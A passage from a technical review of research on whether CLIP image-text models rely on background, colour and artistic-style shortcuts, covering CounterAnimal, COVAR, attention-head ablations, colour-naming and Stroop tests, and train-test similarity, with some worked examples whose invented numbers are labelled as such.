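| ConvNeXt-L (a convolutional network), ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Larger CLIP models have smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop is 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 but 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs helps less, reducing the drop for ViT-L/14 only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Strictly filtering the data helps more than adding data, and the DataComp model has a drop of 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data both make CLIP more robust to misleading backgrounds, and they report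 reaching the same conclusions using effective robustness.

Every CLIP model in the table makes between 1.7 and 2.0 times as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones, and the ratio doesn't fall as the models get larger. The accuracy drop may therefore be smaller in larger models because they recognise animals better everywhere, rather than because the background matters less. A model that recognises animals poorly can also show a small drop. LLaVA 1.5, which answers through a language model, lost only 10.0 points on the hard photographs, but it scored 40.1% on the easy ones with only 20 classes to choose from.

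### The comparison with ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models of the same design. With ViT-B/16, the drop was 10.0 points for the ImageNet model and between 14.4 and 20.9 for the CLIP models, depending on their training data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, by contrast, CLIP models are usually more robust than ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues suggest that large web datasets contain their own false links between animals and backgrounds, which tests designed around ImageNet's flaws don't detect.

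The comparison is biased against CLIP, however, because CounterAnimal's hard photographs are ones on which a CLIP model did badly, much as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets. The ImageNet models were also trained on labelled photographs of the same 45 animals, whereas CLIP is given only their names. When Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's prompts instead of a single template, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN's data at high resolution dropped by only 4.2 points, less than any of their ImageNet models. Even on this test, therefore, the best CLIP models are at least as robust as ImageNet classifiers.

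*From What to How* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about CLIP and ordinary classifiers. It identifies components of CLIP that contribute unexpectedly to confident predictions of a class and, after manual inspection, uses them to find images that could be mistaken for that class. It also includes 50 known dataset artefacts. CLIP separated the true class from these distractors better than linear classifiers did, but it did much worse with ambiguous class names and with text in the image. Which kind of model looks more robust probably depends on which model's mistakes were used to choose the test images.

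### Why training could favour the background

Wang and colleagues also use a simplified model to show that CLIP's training objective doesn't prevent reliance on the background. The model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and two backgrounds, a = 1 and a = −1. The background matches the class with probability p. Each image and each caption has an object feature with mean y and variance σ², and a less noisy background feature with mean μa. The encoders are linear and are trained with a simplified version of CLIP's loss.

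The theorem applies when p is very close to 1 and the background feature is strong enough that μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2. The error rate on images whose background conflicts with the class is then at least about

1 − Φ(κ), where κ has the same sign as σ² + 2 − 2pμ

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As p approaches 1, the condition on μ makes κ zero or negative, so the model gets at least about half of these images wrong. The encoders rely on the background because it is the less noisy way to match an image with its caption.

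Real photographs rarely meet the theorem's condition of an almost perfect link between class and background. Most of the CLIP models in the table classify most of the hard photographs correctly, so presumably either the link in their training data is weaker or the models have learned more about the animals than the theorem assumes. The proof shows that CLIP's objective can produce this shortcut, but not how often the shortcut causes errors in practice.

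### What else differs between the groups

The animal itself often looks different when the background changes. Vultures are easy to recognise against the sky and hard in trees, so the easy photographs show flying birds and the hard ones show perched birds. Flamingos and pelicans are the reverse, easy on water and hard against the sky. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans (a kind of grouse) are easy on snow and hard on grass, but both are white in winter and brown or grey in summer. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M recognised 88.6% of the Arctic foxes on snow and 61.3% of those on grass. The fox's coat probably explains part of that drop, particularly since ImageNet's label for the class includes "white fox".

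Prairie chickens make a better test because they stay brown all year, so a coat change can't explain a drop in accuracy. The same model's accuracy on them fell from 83.8% on grass to 41.4% on snow, although birds in snow might be further from the camera or have their feathers fluffed up. Accuracy on polar bears, which are also the same colour on both backgrounds, fell only from 100% to 90.9%. The effect of the background therefore seems to vary a great deal between animals, even when the animal's colour stays the same.

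### Removing the background

If backgrounds cause the whole gap between easy and hard photographs, removing them should close it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by dividing each photograph into objects with a segmentation model. They placed each object on a plain grey background, cropped the picture around it and enlarged the result. They then took CLIP's prediction for the object where it gave the true class the highest probability. Selecting the object this way requires the correct answer, so the method is a diagnostic test and not a practical classifier.

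When the background was removed, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but it stayed at around 10 points in a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 points in a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN's data. A gap of more than five points remained in every model Rubinstein and colleagues tested. They conclude that backgrounds contribute to the gap but may not be the main cause, since the hard photographs seem harder to classify for other reasons.

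Using the true label to choose the object seems to have had little effect on the result. When the choice was based instead on the confidence of a group of five CLIP models, the gap in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was almost the same, at 8.8 points. Rubinstein and colleagues also checked 100 Waterbirds images and found that the label-based method had picked something other than the bird in only five.

The cropping is a bigger problem. It makes a small animal fill the frame, which could help more on the hard photographs if the animals there are smaller. Some of the 6.5-point reduction in OpenAI's model may therefore come from enlarging the animal instead of removing the scene. On the other hand, a grey cut-out is an unusual picture, and CLIP may find some animals harder to recognise that way. A useful control would crop and enlarge each photograph the same way but keep the background inside the crop.

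Rubinstein and colleagues also cite AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input, as evidence that the gap remains. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, so this result is weak evidence of what happens without a background. On Waterbirds, AlphaCLIP reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy, against 96.0% for ordinary CLIP with grey backgrounds, which suggests that the scene still influenced AlphaCLIP's predictions.

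OpenAI's model began with a larger gap than the other two, but with grey backgrounds all three gaps were between 6 and 10 points. The simplest explanation is that the hard photographs are harder in themselves by roughly that much, and that OpenAI's model also loses a few points because of the scene.

### Tracing errors to regions of the image

*Concept Regions Matter* attributes even less to backgrounds. It asks which part of the image produced each wrong answer, using a method called cluster-based concept importance:

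1. CLIP's image encoder represents each patch of the image as a vector. An algorithm sorts these vectors into seven clusters of similar patches, such as fur, grass and sky.
2. For each cluster in turn, the method stops the class token from attending to those patches and measures how far the similarity between the image and the predicted class falls.
3. These falls produce a map of how important each region was for the prediction.
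4. A separate segmentation model outlines the foreground. If the important regions overlap more with the background than with the foreground, the error counts as background-driven.
5. For the remaining errors, the language model GPT-4o judges from the class names whether the true and predicted classes look alike. If they do, the error counts as fine-grained confusion.

With ViT-B/16, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The shares attributed to background were 6.23% and 7.26%, which *Concept Regions Matter* describes as nearly identical. These must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because the share for fine-grained confusion is 60.4%, which is higher than the error rate in either group.

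Background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of all the easy photographs (6.23% of 32.1%) and 3.4% of all the hard ones (7.26% of 46.6%). They are therefore about 70% more common in the hard group, as one would expect if its backgrounds were more misleading. But the difference is only 1.4 points, so by this measure backgrounds explain about a tenth of the total 14.5-point gap.

This is probably too low, because the method explains the score of the predicted class, but an error depends on the margin between the predicted class and the true one. In an invented example, CLIP mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah. The animal's patches contribute 0.200 to the score for "cheetah" and 0.205 to the score for "jaguar", while the grass contributes 0.050 to "cheetah" and 0.040 to "jaguar". "Cheetah" therefore wins by 0.250 to 0.245. Because 80% of its score comes from the animal, the method would count the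 error as foreground-driven, even though "jaguar" would have won without the grass. This problem is worst for animals that look alike, which account for most of the errors on CounterAnimal.

The segmentation step adds to the bias. Its prompt includes both the class name and "foreground objects", so a bucket or a tree stump may count as foreground even when it acts as a cue to the scene. CounterAnimal also excludes photographs in which the animal is small, which makes an importance map more likely to overlap mainly with the foreground. The outlines are accurate, and their average overlap with human annotations is 0.93 on a large set of ImageNet images.

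It is also unclear which layers the masking applies to. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes masking at every layer, but the supplement describes masking only in the final block. By then, the patches on the animal's body have already exchanged information with the patches around them, so masking the grass would not remove the information from the grass that the animal's patches already contain.

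The method can miss large background effects. On Waterbirds, it assigns the background an average of only 16% of the importance in images that CLIP gets wrong, even though changing the background can change accuracy by tens of points. A low background share on CounterAnimal therefore doesn't rule out a substantial background effect. The method is better at finding errors in which the background dominates the score than errors in which it decides between classes with similar scores.

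### Changing only the background

*Concept Regions Matter* also contains some of the best evidence on the other side. It built a new dataset, COVAR, from 50 ImageNet photographs of each of 33 classes. It used an image-editing model, Emu2, to make 20 versions of each photograph with different backgrounds, such as a railway track, a desert, a snowy landscape, a living room and a night-time city, for a total of 33,000 images. Emu2 was instructed to change only the background.

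The average accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the originals. Accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live along streams). The objects came from the same photographs on every background, so the differences in pose and coat that complicate CounterAnimal shouldn't arise.

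However, the editing could have damaged the objects. In a study, 41 participants gave the edits an average score of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object. That rules out obvious damage, but a viewer might not notice a slight change in a lizard's scales or a bird's markings, and CLIP may need these details to distinguish similar species. The least affected classes include some with very distinctive shapes, while several of the worst affected closely resemble other ImageNet classes, which suggests that lost detail may explain some of the errors.

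*Concept Regions Matter* reports that ViT-B/16 gets 47.8% of the edited images wrong, and the cluster method counts 15.6% of these errors as background-driven. Those errors make up about 7.5% of all the images, which is less than a third of the accuracy lost. The accuracy loss and the cluster method's count therefore can't both be accurate measures of how much the scene matters. Either the cluster method misses most of the background's effect, or most of the loss comes from something else, probably damage to the object.

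Damage can't explain which wrong answers CLIP gives. The supplement lists the classes that CLIP predicted most often for each background, averaged over all the objects. For railway tracks these were locomotives, bullet trains and freight cars, although neither bullet trains nor freight cars are among the 33 classes. CLIP also mistook a barn spider on a beach for a crab, and a shrunken elephant beside a railway for a freight car. Blurring or distorting an elephant should produce errors of many kinds, rather than mostly things that run on rails. The scene therefore changes CLIP's answers on these images, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

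Comparing edited images that have different backgrounds would give a better estimate of the scene's effect on accuracy than comparing edited images with originals. If Emu2 edited both the image of a camel in a desert and the image of the same camel on a railway track, any general loss of quality should affect them about equally. The difference in accuracy between them would then be mostly due to the scene.

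### The comparison of 18 models

*Concept Regions Matter* ran 18 CLIP and SigLIP models on COVAR. The table shows results for some of them on the images with edited backgrounds. The last column multiplies each model's error rate by the share of its errors driven by the background.

| Model and training data | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | As a share of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
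| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/32, SigLIP 2 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 |

Most of these models make background-driven errors on a similar share of all images. ViT-H/14 is 17 points more accurate than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but only about two of those points come from fewer background-driven errors. The two models with the highest shares divide the image into 32-pixel patches. A patch that large at the edge of an object also contains some of the scene, which may make the object and scene harder to separate. Patch size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's ViT-B/32 uses patches of the same size without making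 unusually many of these errors.

*Concept Regions Matter* gives only weak evidence that DataComp's filtered data reduces reliance on the background. In the ViT-L/14 models, the background-driven share is 15.7% with DataComp and 16.9% with LAION-2B, but in ViT-B/32 it is much higher with DataComp than with OpenAI's data. CounterAnimal supports the claim better, because the DataComp model's gap there was smaller to begin with and hardly changed when the background was removed.

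COVAR also changes the same images in other ways, such as rotating them, shrinking the object or showing it from a new viewpoint. A new viewpoint reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 26.1% but barely changed the background-driven share, so many failures on unusual photographs are evidently failures to recognise the object. Shrinking the object reduced accuracy about as much, to 25.0%, and more than doubled the background-driven share to 33.9%. CLIP may rely more on the scene when the object is small. But shrinking the object also enlarges the background, so an importance map is more likely to overlap with the background even if CLIP relies on it no more than before.

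### Ablating the place heads

None of these experiments changes an attention head, so they can't show whether the heads with place labels cause the errors. Yeo and colleagues tested this on CounterAnimal's hard photographs. In ViT-L/14, ablating the place heads lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, which selects heads by their effect on the margin, raised accuracy by 0.2 points. That is about a dozen of the 5,926 photographs, too few to count as an improvement.

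On Waterbirds, ablating place heads in the same model raised worst-group accuracy by 17 to 25 points. On CounterAnimal, these heads seem to help more than they hurt, even on the backgrounds where CLIP does worst. If they were a major cause of CLIP's errors on natural photographs, ablating them should have helped at least somewhat there. This is the strongest evidence against extending the conclusions from Waterbirds to ordinary photographs.

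The choice of classes may explain much of the contrast, since Waterbirds has only two and their names refer to landscapes. Yeo and colleagues probably had CLIP choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, as Wang and colleagues did, because their starting accuracy is almost the same as the one Wang and colleagues report for the LAION-2B ViT-L/14. Many of these classes are household objects and vehicles. A grassy field makes CLIP favour animals over classes such as "dishwasher" and "electric locomotive", even if it also makes CLIP more likely to mistake a polar bear for another animal. Ablating the place heads removes both effects, which can lower accuracy overall.

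A narrower version of the shortcut view could therefore still be true, in which place heads push CLIP towards the wrong choice between similar animals but help it with the rest of the list. The hard group's accuracy alone cannot show whether this happens. Measuring whether the ablation reduces the gap between the easy and hard groups, and how it changes the margin between the true animal and the one CLIP wrongly chose, would be more informative.

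### Geography

Place cues can also be geographic. Madasu and colleagues found that CLIP's location heads help it name the country in a photograph, but this doesn't show whether geographic information also causes CLIP to misname objects.

Several datasets allow comparisons of accuracy between regions. Dollar Street contains photographs of household items from homes in many countries and records each family's income. For GeoDE, people in several world regions photographed everyday objects on request. GeoNet contains pictures from the United States and Asia. Lower accuracy in one region would show that a model serves people there less well, but the difference could have at least three causes.

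The object itself may look different. A stove can be an electric hob in one home and a clay hearth in another, and a model that has seen few clay hearths may misclassify one against any background. The surroundings may also differ, so that CLIP mistakes an ordinary cooking pot on an earth floor for another kind of container. Or the class name may fit local objects poorly, since English words such as "stove" or "wardrobe" suggest particular designs. Only the effect of the surroundings is a shortcut in the sense relevant to place heads. If the object itself looks different, training on more examples from that region is probably the better remedy, and ablating a geography head could even remove information that helps CLIP recognise the local design.

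Household income complicates comparisons between countries, because poorer homes may have both different objects and different rooms. Matching homes by income would help, but separating the effect of the object from that of the room would require putting the same object in both settings.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The same design would work for animals. For each kind of animal in CounterAnimal, researchers could cut the animals out of the easy and hard photographs and paste each one onto both types of background. Every picture would then be a composite, even when the animal is pasted back onto its original type of background, so pasting artefacts would affect all four combinations. The animal should keep its size and position to avoid the cropping problem. The table uses invented numbers to show possible results.

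| Accuracy (%, invented) | Easy background | Hard background |
|---|---|---|
| Animal from an easy photograph | 82 | 76 |
| Animal from a hard photograph | 72 | 66 |

In this example, the background accounts for 6 points of the 16-point gap and the animal for 10. Most of the gap should be between the columns if Wang and colleagues are right that the background causes it, and between the rows if the hard photographs mainly show animals that are harder to recognise.

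The composites would also show which heads are responsible. For each animal, researchers could swap only the background and measure the change in each head's contribution to the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Averaging these changes over many animals would rank the heads without relying on their labels. Researchers could then ablate the place heads and see whether the difference between the columns shrinks while the difference between the rows stays the same. If it does, these heads cause the background errors. If the columns differ as much as before, the background must affect the score through other parts of the model.

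A smaller version of this test can use unedited photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns CounterAnimal into choices between two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. It trains a model on pictures that show each animal on only one background, then swaps the backgrounds in most of the test pictures. Zero-shot CLIP needs no such training, and the easy background for one of these birds is already the hard one for the other. If snow acts as a shortcut, it should raise the score of "ptarmigan" relative to "prairie chicken" for both birds. If prairie chickens on snow are merely hard to see, CLIP should mislabel them in many different ways, without favouring "ptarmigan".

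## Whether colour changes CLIP's predictions

Colour is harder to test than place because it usually belongs to the object. Being yellow is much of what makes a lemon look like a lemon, whereas the lake behind a gull is not part of the gull. Most research on colour in CLIP also measures something other than shortcuts, such as whether the image vector contains colour information or whether CLIP can name an object's colour. Colour is a shortcut only if changing it changes which object CLIP names, and there is much less evidence about that.

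### Colour in the image vector

CLIP encodes colour. Several of its late attention heads have colour labels, and Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, found colour-selective neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet patches that activated it most, turned them grey and measured how far the activation fell. They found that colour selectivity was slightly less common than in networks trained to recognise objects, and suggest that CLIP was first trained on ImageNet and lost some colour neurons when it later learned to read. This explanation is probably wrong, because OpenAI trained CLIP from scratch on image-text pairs.

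*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared the image vectors of pictures with those of their greyscale copies. The average cosine similarity was about 0.90 in one collection and 0.89 in another, which the paper interprets as a sign that colour plays a fairly limited role.

Class scores can still change enough to affect a prediction. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45 apart. Suppose the text vectors of two classes have a cosine of 0.8, so their difference d has length 0.63. Losing the colour could then change the margin by up to 0.45 × 0.63 ≈ 0.28. An eighth of that would wipe out a margin of 0.035, the larger of the two in the invented waterbird example. The actual change depends on how far the image vector moves along d, which can't be worked out from the cosine alone.

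### Naming the colours of simple shapes

Arias and colleagues tested colour naming on 440,000 pictures, each showing one simple shape on a plain background. CLIP can't answer a question, so they completed a sentence such as "The color of the object is {}" with each of 11 colour names and counted the sentence that best matched the picture as CLIP's choice. The table shows how often CLIP picked the right colour. "Neutral" means black, white or grey.

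| Picture | Object's colour (%) | Background's colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured object, coloured background | 83.41 | 81.34 |
| Coloured object, neutral background | 92.85 | 5.46 |
| Neutral object, coloured background | 0.15 | 99.95 |
| Neutral object, neutral background | 73.69 | 70.88 |

When the shape and the background both had a colour other than black, white or grey, CLIP usually matched the right colour to the sentence. The wording of the text had a large effect. When the text was only a colour name, CLIP picked the background's colour in 78.62% of these pictures. CLIP almost never described a grey triangle on a pink background as grey. Arias and colleagues suspect that black, white and grey are so common as backgrounds in image datasets that CLIP doesn't learn to treat them as colours.

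These tests show that colour affects CLIP's final score and that CLIP can sometimes match a colour to the right part of the picture. They don't show whether a pink background makes CLIP more likely to mistake a triangle for something else, because the candidate texts named only colours.

### Colour words in the wrong ink

In the Stroop test from psychology, people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Arias and colleagues gave CLIP a version of this test with the sentence "The word is written in {} font". On a white background, CLIP picked the ink colour in 16.7% of cases and the written word in 81.1%. On a coloured background, it picked the written word in 59.5%, the background colour in 38.0% and the ink colour in 2.4%.

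Changing the sentence to refer to the background's colour hardly altered these results, with 59.6% for the written word and 38.6% for the background. CLIP therefore seems to pick the background because it fills most of the picture, not because of the sentence's wording.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with every combination of ten colour words and ten inks in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (October 2026). CLIP and SigLIP 2 made no mistakes when word and ink agreed. In the 90 pictures where they disagreed, CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of cases and the ink in 20.0%. SigLIP 2 identified the word every time and the ink in 5% to 6% of cases, below the 10% expected from guessing. On a set of 23,338 pictures with varied textures and brightness, CLIP scored 99.5% for the word and 15.9% for the ink.

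In a control test, Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a colour, and CLIP picked the ink colour about 78% of the time. CLIP can therefore detect ink colour, so its failure in the main test must come mostly from competition with the colour word.

Teker and colleagues looked for the source of this imbalance in CLIP's image vectors. Adding words to plain coloured pictures pushed the vectors further apart than adding colour to grey words did. They also tried to edit the vectors directly. For each ink, they averaged the vectors of all pictures in that ink, using only the dimensions that responded consistently to it, and they did the same for each word. To change red to blue, they subtracted one average from the vector E and added the other:

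E′ = E − μ(red) + μ(blue)

An edit succeeded if E′ was more similar to the sentence for the new colour than to the sentence for the old one. Editing the word worked for every pair, but editing the ink worked for only 36.7% of pairs and had almost no effect on average. The averages for inks were less than half as long as those for words (2.99 against 6.36). The ink averages also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine of about 0.79, so exchanging one for another changes little. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate colour if CLIP spreads it over many dimensions. Thin letters also contain few coloured pixels, so a large coloured object might produce a stronger signal.

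Some of their other results suggest that colour can matter more than the main test implies. For a generated picture of a green "STOP" sign, CLIP scored the description of the colour at 0.83 and the description of the word at 0.17. LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, named the ink colour in 54.4% of the mismatched pictures. The encoder evidently keeps more information about ink colour than CLIP uses when it matches pictures to sentences.

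In the Stroop test, colour is the correct answer and the word is the distraction, which is the reverse of a colour shortcut. The results suggest that colour is a weak signal next to a readable colour word. Most photographs of lemons contain no such word, so the relevant test would compare colour with shape, which the Stroop test doesn't do.

### A lemon next to an eggplant

*When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP could name the colour of one of two different fruits or vegetables, using photographs placed side by side on a white background. With a single object, CLIP picked the right colour out of five 92.9% of the time. With two objects, it was right only 1.1% of the time and picked the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. For a lemon next to an eggplant, the best match was "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple". The relative size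 and position of the two objects made almost no difference.

Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They argue that CLIP compares the set of concepts in a sentence with the set in a picture, without tracking which colour belongs to which object. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow lemon" leaves out the eggplant, while "purple lemon" covers both objects because purple suggests an eggplant.

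A small calculation with invented vectors shows how this could work. Let l, y, e and p be vectors of length 1 for lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple. Suppose that l and y have an inner product of 0.6, that e and p do too, and that all other pairs are at right angles. Let the picture's vector be the sum of all four, and let each phrase's vector be the sum of the vectors for its two words. Then

⟨l + y + e + p, l + y⟩ = ⟨l + y + e + p, l + p⟩ = 3.2

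The two phrases score equally before CLIP divides by the lengths of their vectors. The words "yellow" and "lemon" are partly redundant, so their vectors overlap and their sum has length √3.2 ≈ 1.79, whereas the sum for "purple lemon" has length √2 ≈ 1.41. After also dividing by the picture's length of 2.53, the correct phrase, "yellow lemon", scores lower, with a cosine of 0.71 compared with 0.89 for "purple lemon".

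The same calculation predicts a tie if neither object has its usual colour. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, and the vectors for these colours are at right angles to all the others, "red lemon" and "green lemon" both score 0.71. Yamada and colleagues found something close to this in generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours. CLIP picked the correct object's colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time.

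This kind of association could also create a shortcut when CLIP names objects. In the invented example, an ordinary lemon has the vector l + y, which scores 0.89 for "lemon" and 0 for "eggplant". A purple lemon has the vector l + p, which scores 0.71 for "lemon" and 0.42 for "eggplant". CLIP still names the purple lemon correctly, but the margin is less than a third as large. If the lemon's shape were hard to make out and contributed only half as much, "eggplant" would score higher. Yamada and colleagues tested whether CLIP could match a colour, a part or a related word to an object that the text already named. They did not test whether an object's colour changes the name CLIP gives it, so their results make this shortcut plausible but do not confirm it.

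To compare models, they used a bias score between 0 and 1:

bias = (share picking the other object's colour − share picking the right colour + 1) / 2

CLIP had a bias score of 0.961, and versions with encoders of different sizes scored between 0.860 and 0.961. OFA, a model trained only to generate text, scored 0.111. Yamada and colleagues then added a layer to CLIP that processes image and text together, and trained it to answer questions about pictures. The bias score fell to 0.371, but accuracy on the unnaturally coloured pictures also fell, from 43.6% to 21.6%, so the new layer had apparently learned the usual colours of objects instead of how to find an object's colour in the picture.

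In the later tests with simple shapes, CLIP usually distinguished the object's colour from the background's, which suggests that it can sometimes keep track of where a colour belongs. The words "object" and "background" don't imply a colour, so the association that misleads CLIP about lemons can't interfere. That can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP did no better than chance on fruit in unnatural colours, where the association is also absent. Perhaps a background is easier to tell from an object than one fruit is from another, because the background surrounds everything else.

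### Fruit in unusual colours

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, come closer to testing whether colour changes the name CLIP gives an object. Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 81.02% on a public dataset of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They then paired every name with each of nine colours, searched the web for pictures of each combination, such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand. On the resulting 6,050 images, accuracy was 51.25%. CLIP often picked a class that matched the colour, such as "lemon" for a yellow eggplant.

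It is unclear how much of the 30-point drop comes from colour. The new set includes sketches, drawings and artificially coloured fruit, so the pictures also differ in style and in how easy the object is to recognise. Because every name was combined with every colour, the set also includes ordinary cases such as "green apple", which probably make the drop smaller than it would be for unusual colours alone. When Gare and colleagues used descriptions chosen from images as prompts instead of plain class names, accuracy rose to 85.63% on the original set and 55.09% on the new one, but the gap stayed about the same.

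The kinds of mistakes CLIP makes are better evidence of a shortcut than their total number. If the pictures were merely hard, CLIP should mistake a yellow eggplant for many different things, not mainly yellow ones. Gare and colleagues show examples of colour-matched mistakes but don't report what share of the errors they make up. Counting these mistakes and comparing the count with the number expected by chance would make the case for a shortcut much stronger.

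In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing colour alone, but their pictures contain printed words instead of objects. They varied the hue of a word and measured where CLIP's image vector fell on scales built from text vectors, such as one from negative to positive feeling. Several words moved towards the positive end in green and towards the negative end in blue. Colour can therefore change how well a picture matches a text that doesn't mention colour, as a shortcut would require. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to change the name CLIP gives an object.

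The evidence from natural photographs is more reassuring. *ImageNet-X* (2022) labels ImageNet pictures by how they differ from three typical examples of their class, and colour is one of its 16 factors. As described earlier, Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models did better on pictures with unusual colours than ImageNet models of the same overall accuracy. But an unusually dark apple is a milder test than a purple lemon, and the photographs weren't chosen so that their colour would suggest a different class.

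### When colour is good evidence

Colour is often good evidence about the class, so removing it makes the task harder for any model that uses it properly. A loss of accuracy after a change of colour therefore doesn't by itself show that colour was a shortcut. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (*The Shape of Events*, 2026) found that the accuracy of a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 62.4% when they converted the test pictures to greyscale. This network isn't a CLIP model, so the size of the loss may not carry over to CLIP, but the result does show that ordinary classifiers get a lot of useful information from colour.

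Greyscale pictures could help to separate the two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP classifies 80% of fruit correctly in natural colours, 68% in greyscale and 50% in the colours of other fruit. The first 12 points of the loss would come from removing useful colour evidence, and the other 18 from adding misleading colours. The split would be only approximate, because greyscale is itself a cue. One of the colour heads in ViT-L/14 has "High-contrast black and white" among its descriptions, so greyscale would probably change its output.

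The wording of the prompt also affects how much colour matters. A popular way to improve zero-shot accuracy is to add descriptions written by a language model, which for a strawberry might mention that it is red. Gare and colleagues point out that every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing, so this description makes the correct label a worse match for the image. Overall, though, such descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 31.58% to 33.75% in their results, perhaps because most of them describe properties that a drawing keeps.

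### The colour heads

Even if colour causes some of CLIP's mistakes, the heads with colour labels may not be responsible. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by ablating those heads and checking whether CLIP makes fewer mistakes on objects in the wrong colour. Madasu and colleagues disabled the colour heads on CIFAR-10 and found that it made little difference, but the colours in those pictures weren't misleading. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* ablated heads one by one, but it measured retrieval, not the effect of changing colours. The CLIP model in the fruit experiment has a convolutional encoder, so its errors can't be traced to the labelled heads of a vision transformer.

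Ablating the colour heads might not help much. As with place, information about colour could also reach the score through heads with other labels, such as those for food or plants. Some colour heads are useful too, like the one Yeo and colleagues found among the class heads in ViT-H/14.

Yamada and colleagues recoloured their original photographs of fruit, keeping each object's shape the same. They used these pictures to test colour naming, but someone could run them again with the names of the fruits as classes. The change in a head's share of the margin between, say, "lemon" and "eggplant" from each original to its recoloured version would show how much that head contributes to a colour error. Ablating the colour heads should then raise accuracy on the recoloured fruit and perhaps lower it on the originals, just as ablating the place heads raised accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds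 and lowered it for birds on matching ones. If removing the same number of other heads worked just as well, the colour labels would not have helped to find the cause.

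## Whether photographic and artistic style changes CLIP's predictions

Style here means the medium of a picture and the way it is rendered, such as a photograph, a pencil sketch, an oil painting or a snapshot with heavy film grain. Unlike a change of place, a change of style usually affects the whole image, not just the background, and often doesn't favour any class the way a lake favours waterbirds. Pencil lines, for example, are no more typical of gulls than of terns.

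As with place, a change of style can cause an error only if it changes the class margin. If turning a photograph into a sketch changes the output of the style heads by a vector s, those heads change the margin by ⟨s, d⟩, where d is the difference between the two class vectors. This is probably close to zero for "gull" against "tern", but it could be large when one of the classes is ImageNet's "comic book".

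In an invented example, the object heads score "gull" above both "tern" and "comic book" by 0.020 in a photograph, but by only 0.008 in a sketch, because the sketch has no colour or feather texture. The style heads score "gull" and "tern" equally, but in the sketch they score "comic book" above "gull" by 0.015. In total, the sketch's score for "gull" is 0.008 higher than for "tern" and 0.007 lower than for "comic book". Only the loss to "comic book" involves a shortcut. The margin over "tern" shrinks because the sketch lacks evidence about the bird, and ablating the style heads would not restore it.

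Low accuracy on sketches is therefore weak evidence of a style shortcut. High accuracy is also ambiguous. In 2021, CLIP scored far higher than ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which could mean that CLIP doesn't use style to classify images, or that its training data included most classes in most styles.

### Removing close matches of the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on sketches because its training data contains nearly the same sketches. They measured image similarity as the cosine between the images' vectors in a trained CLIP model. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match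 and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation doesn't establish that the duplicates caused the higher accuracy, since objects that people draw often may also be easier to recognise.

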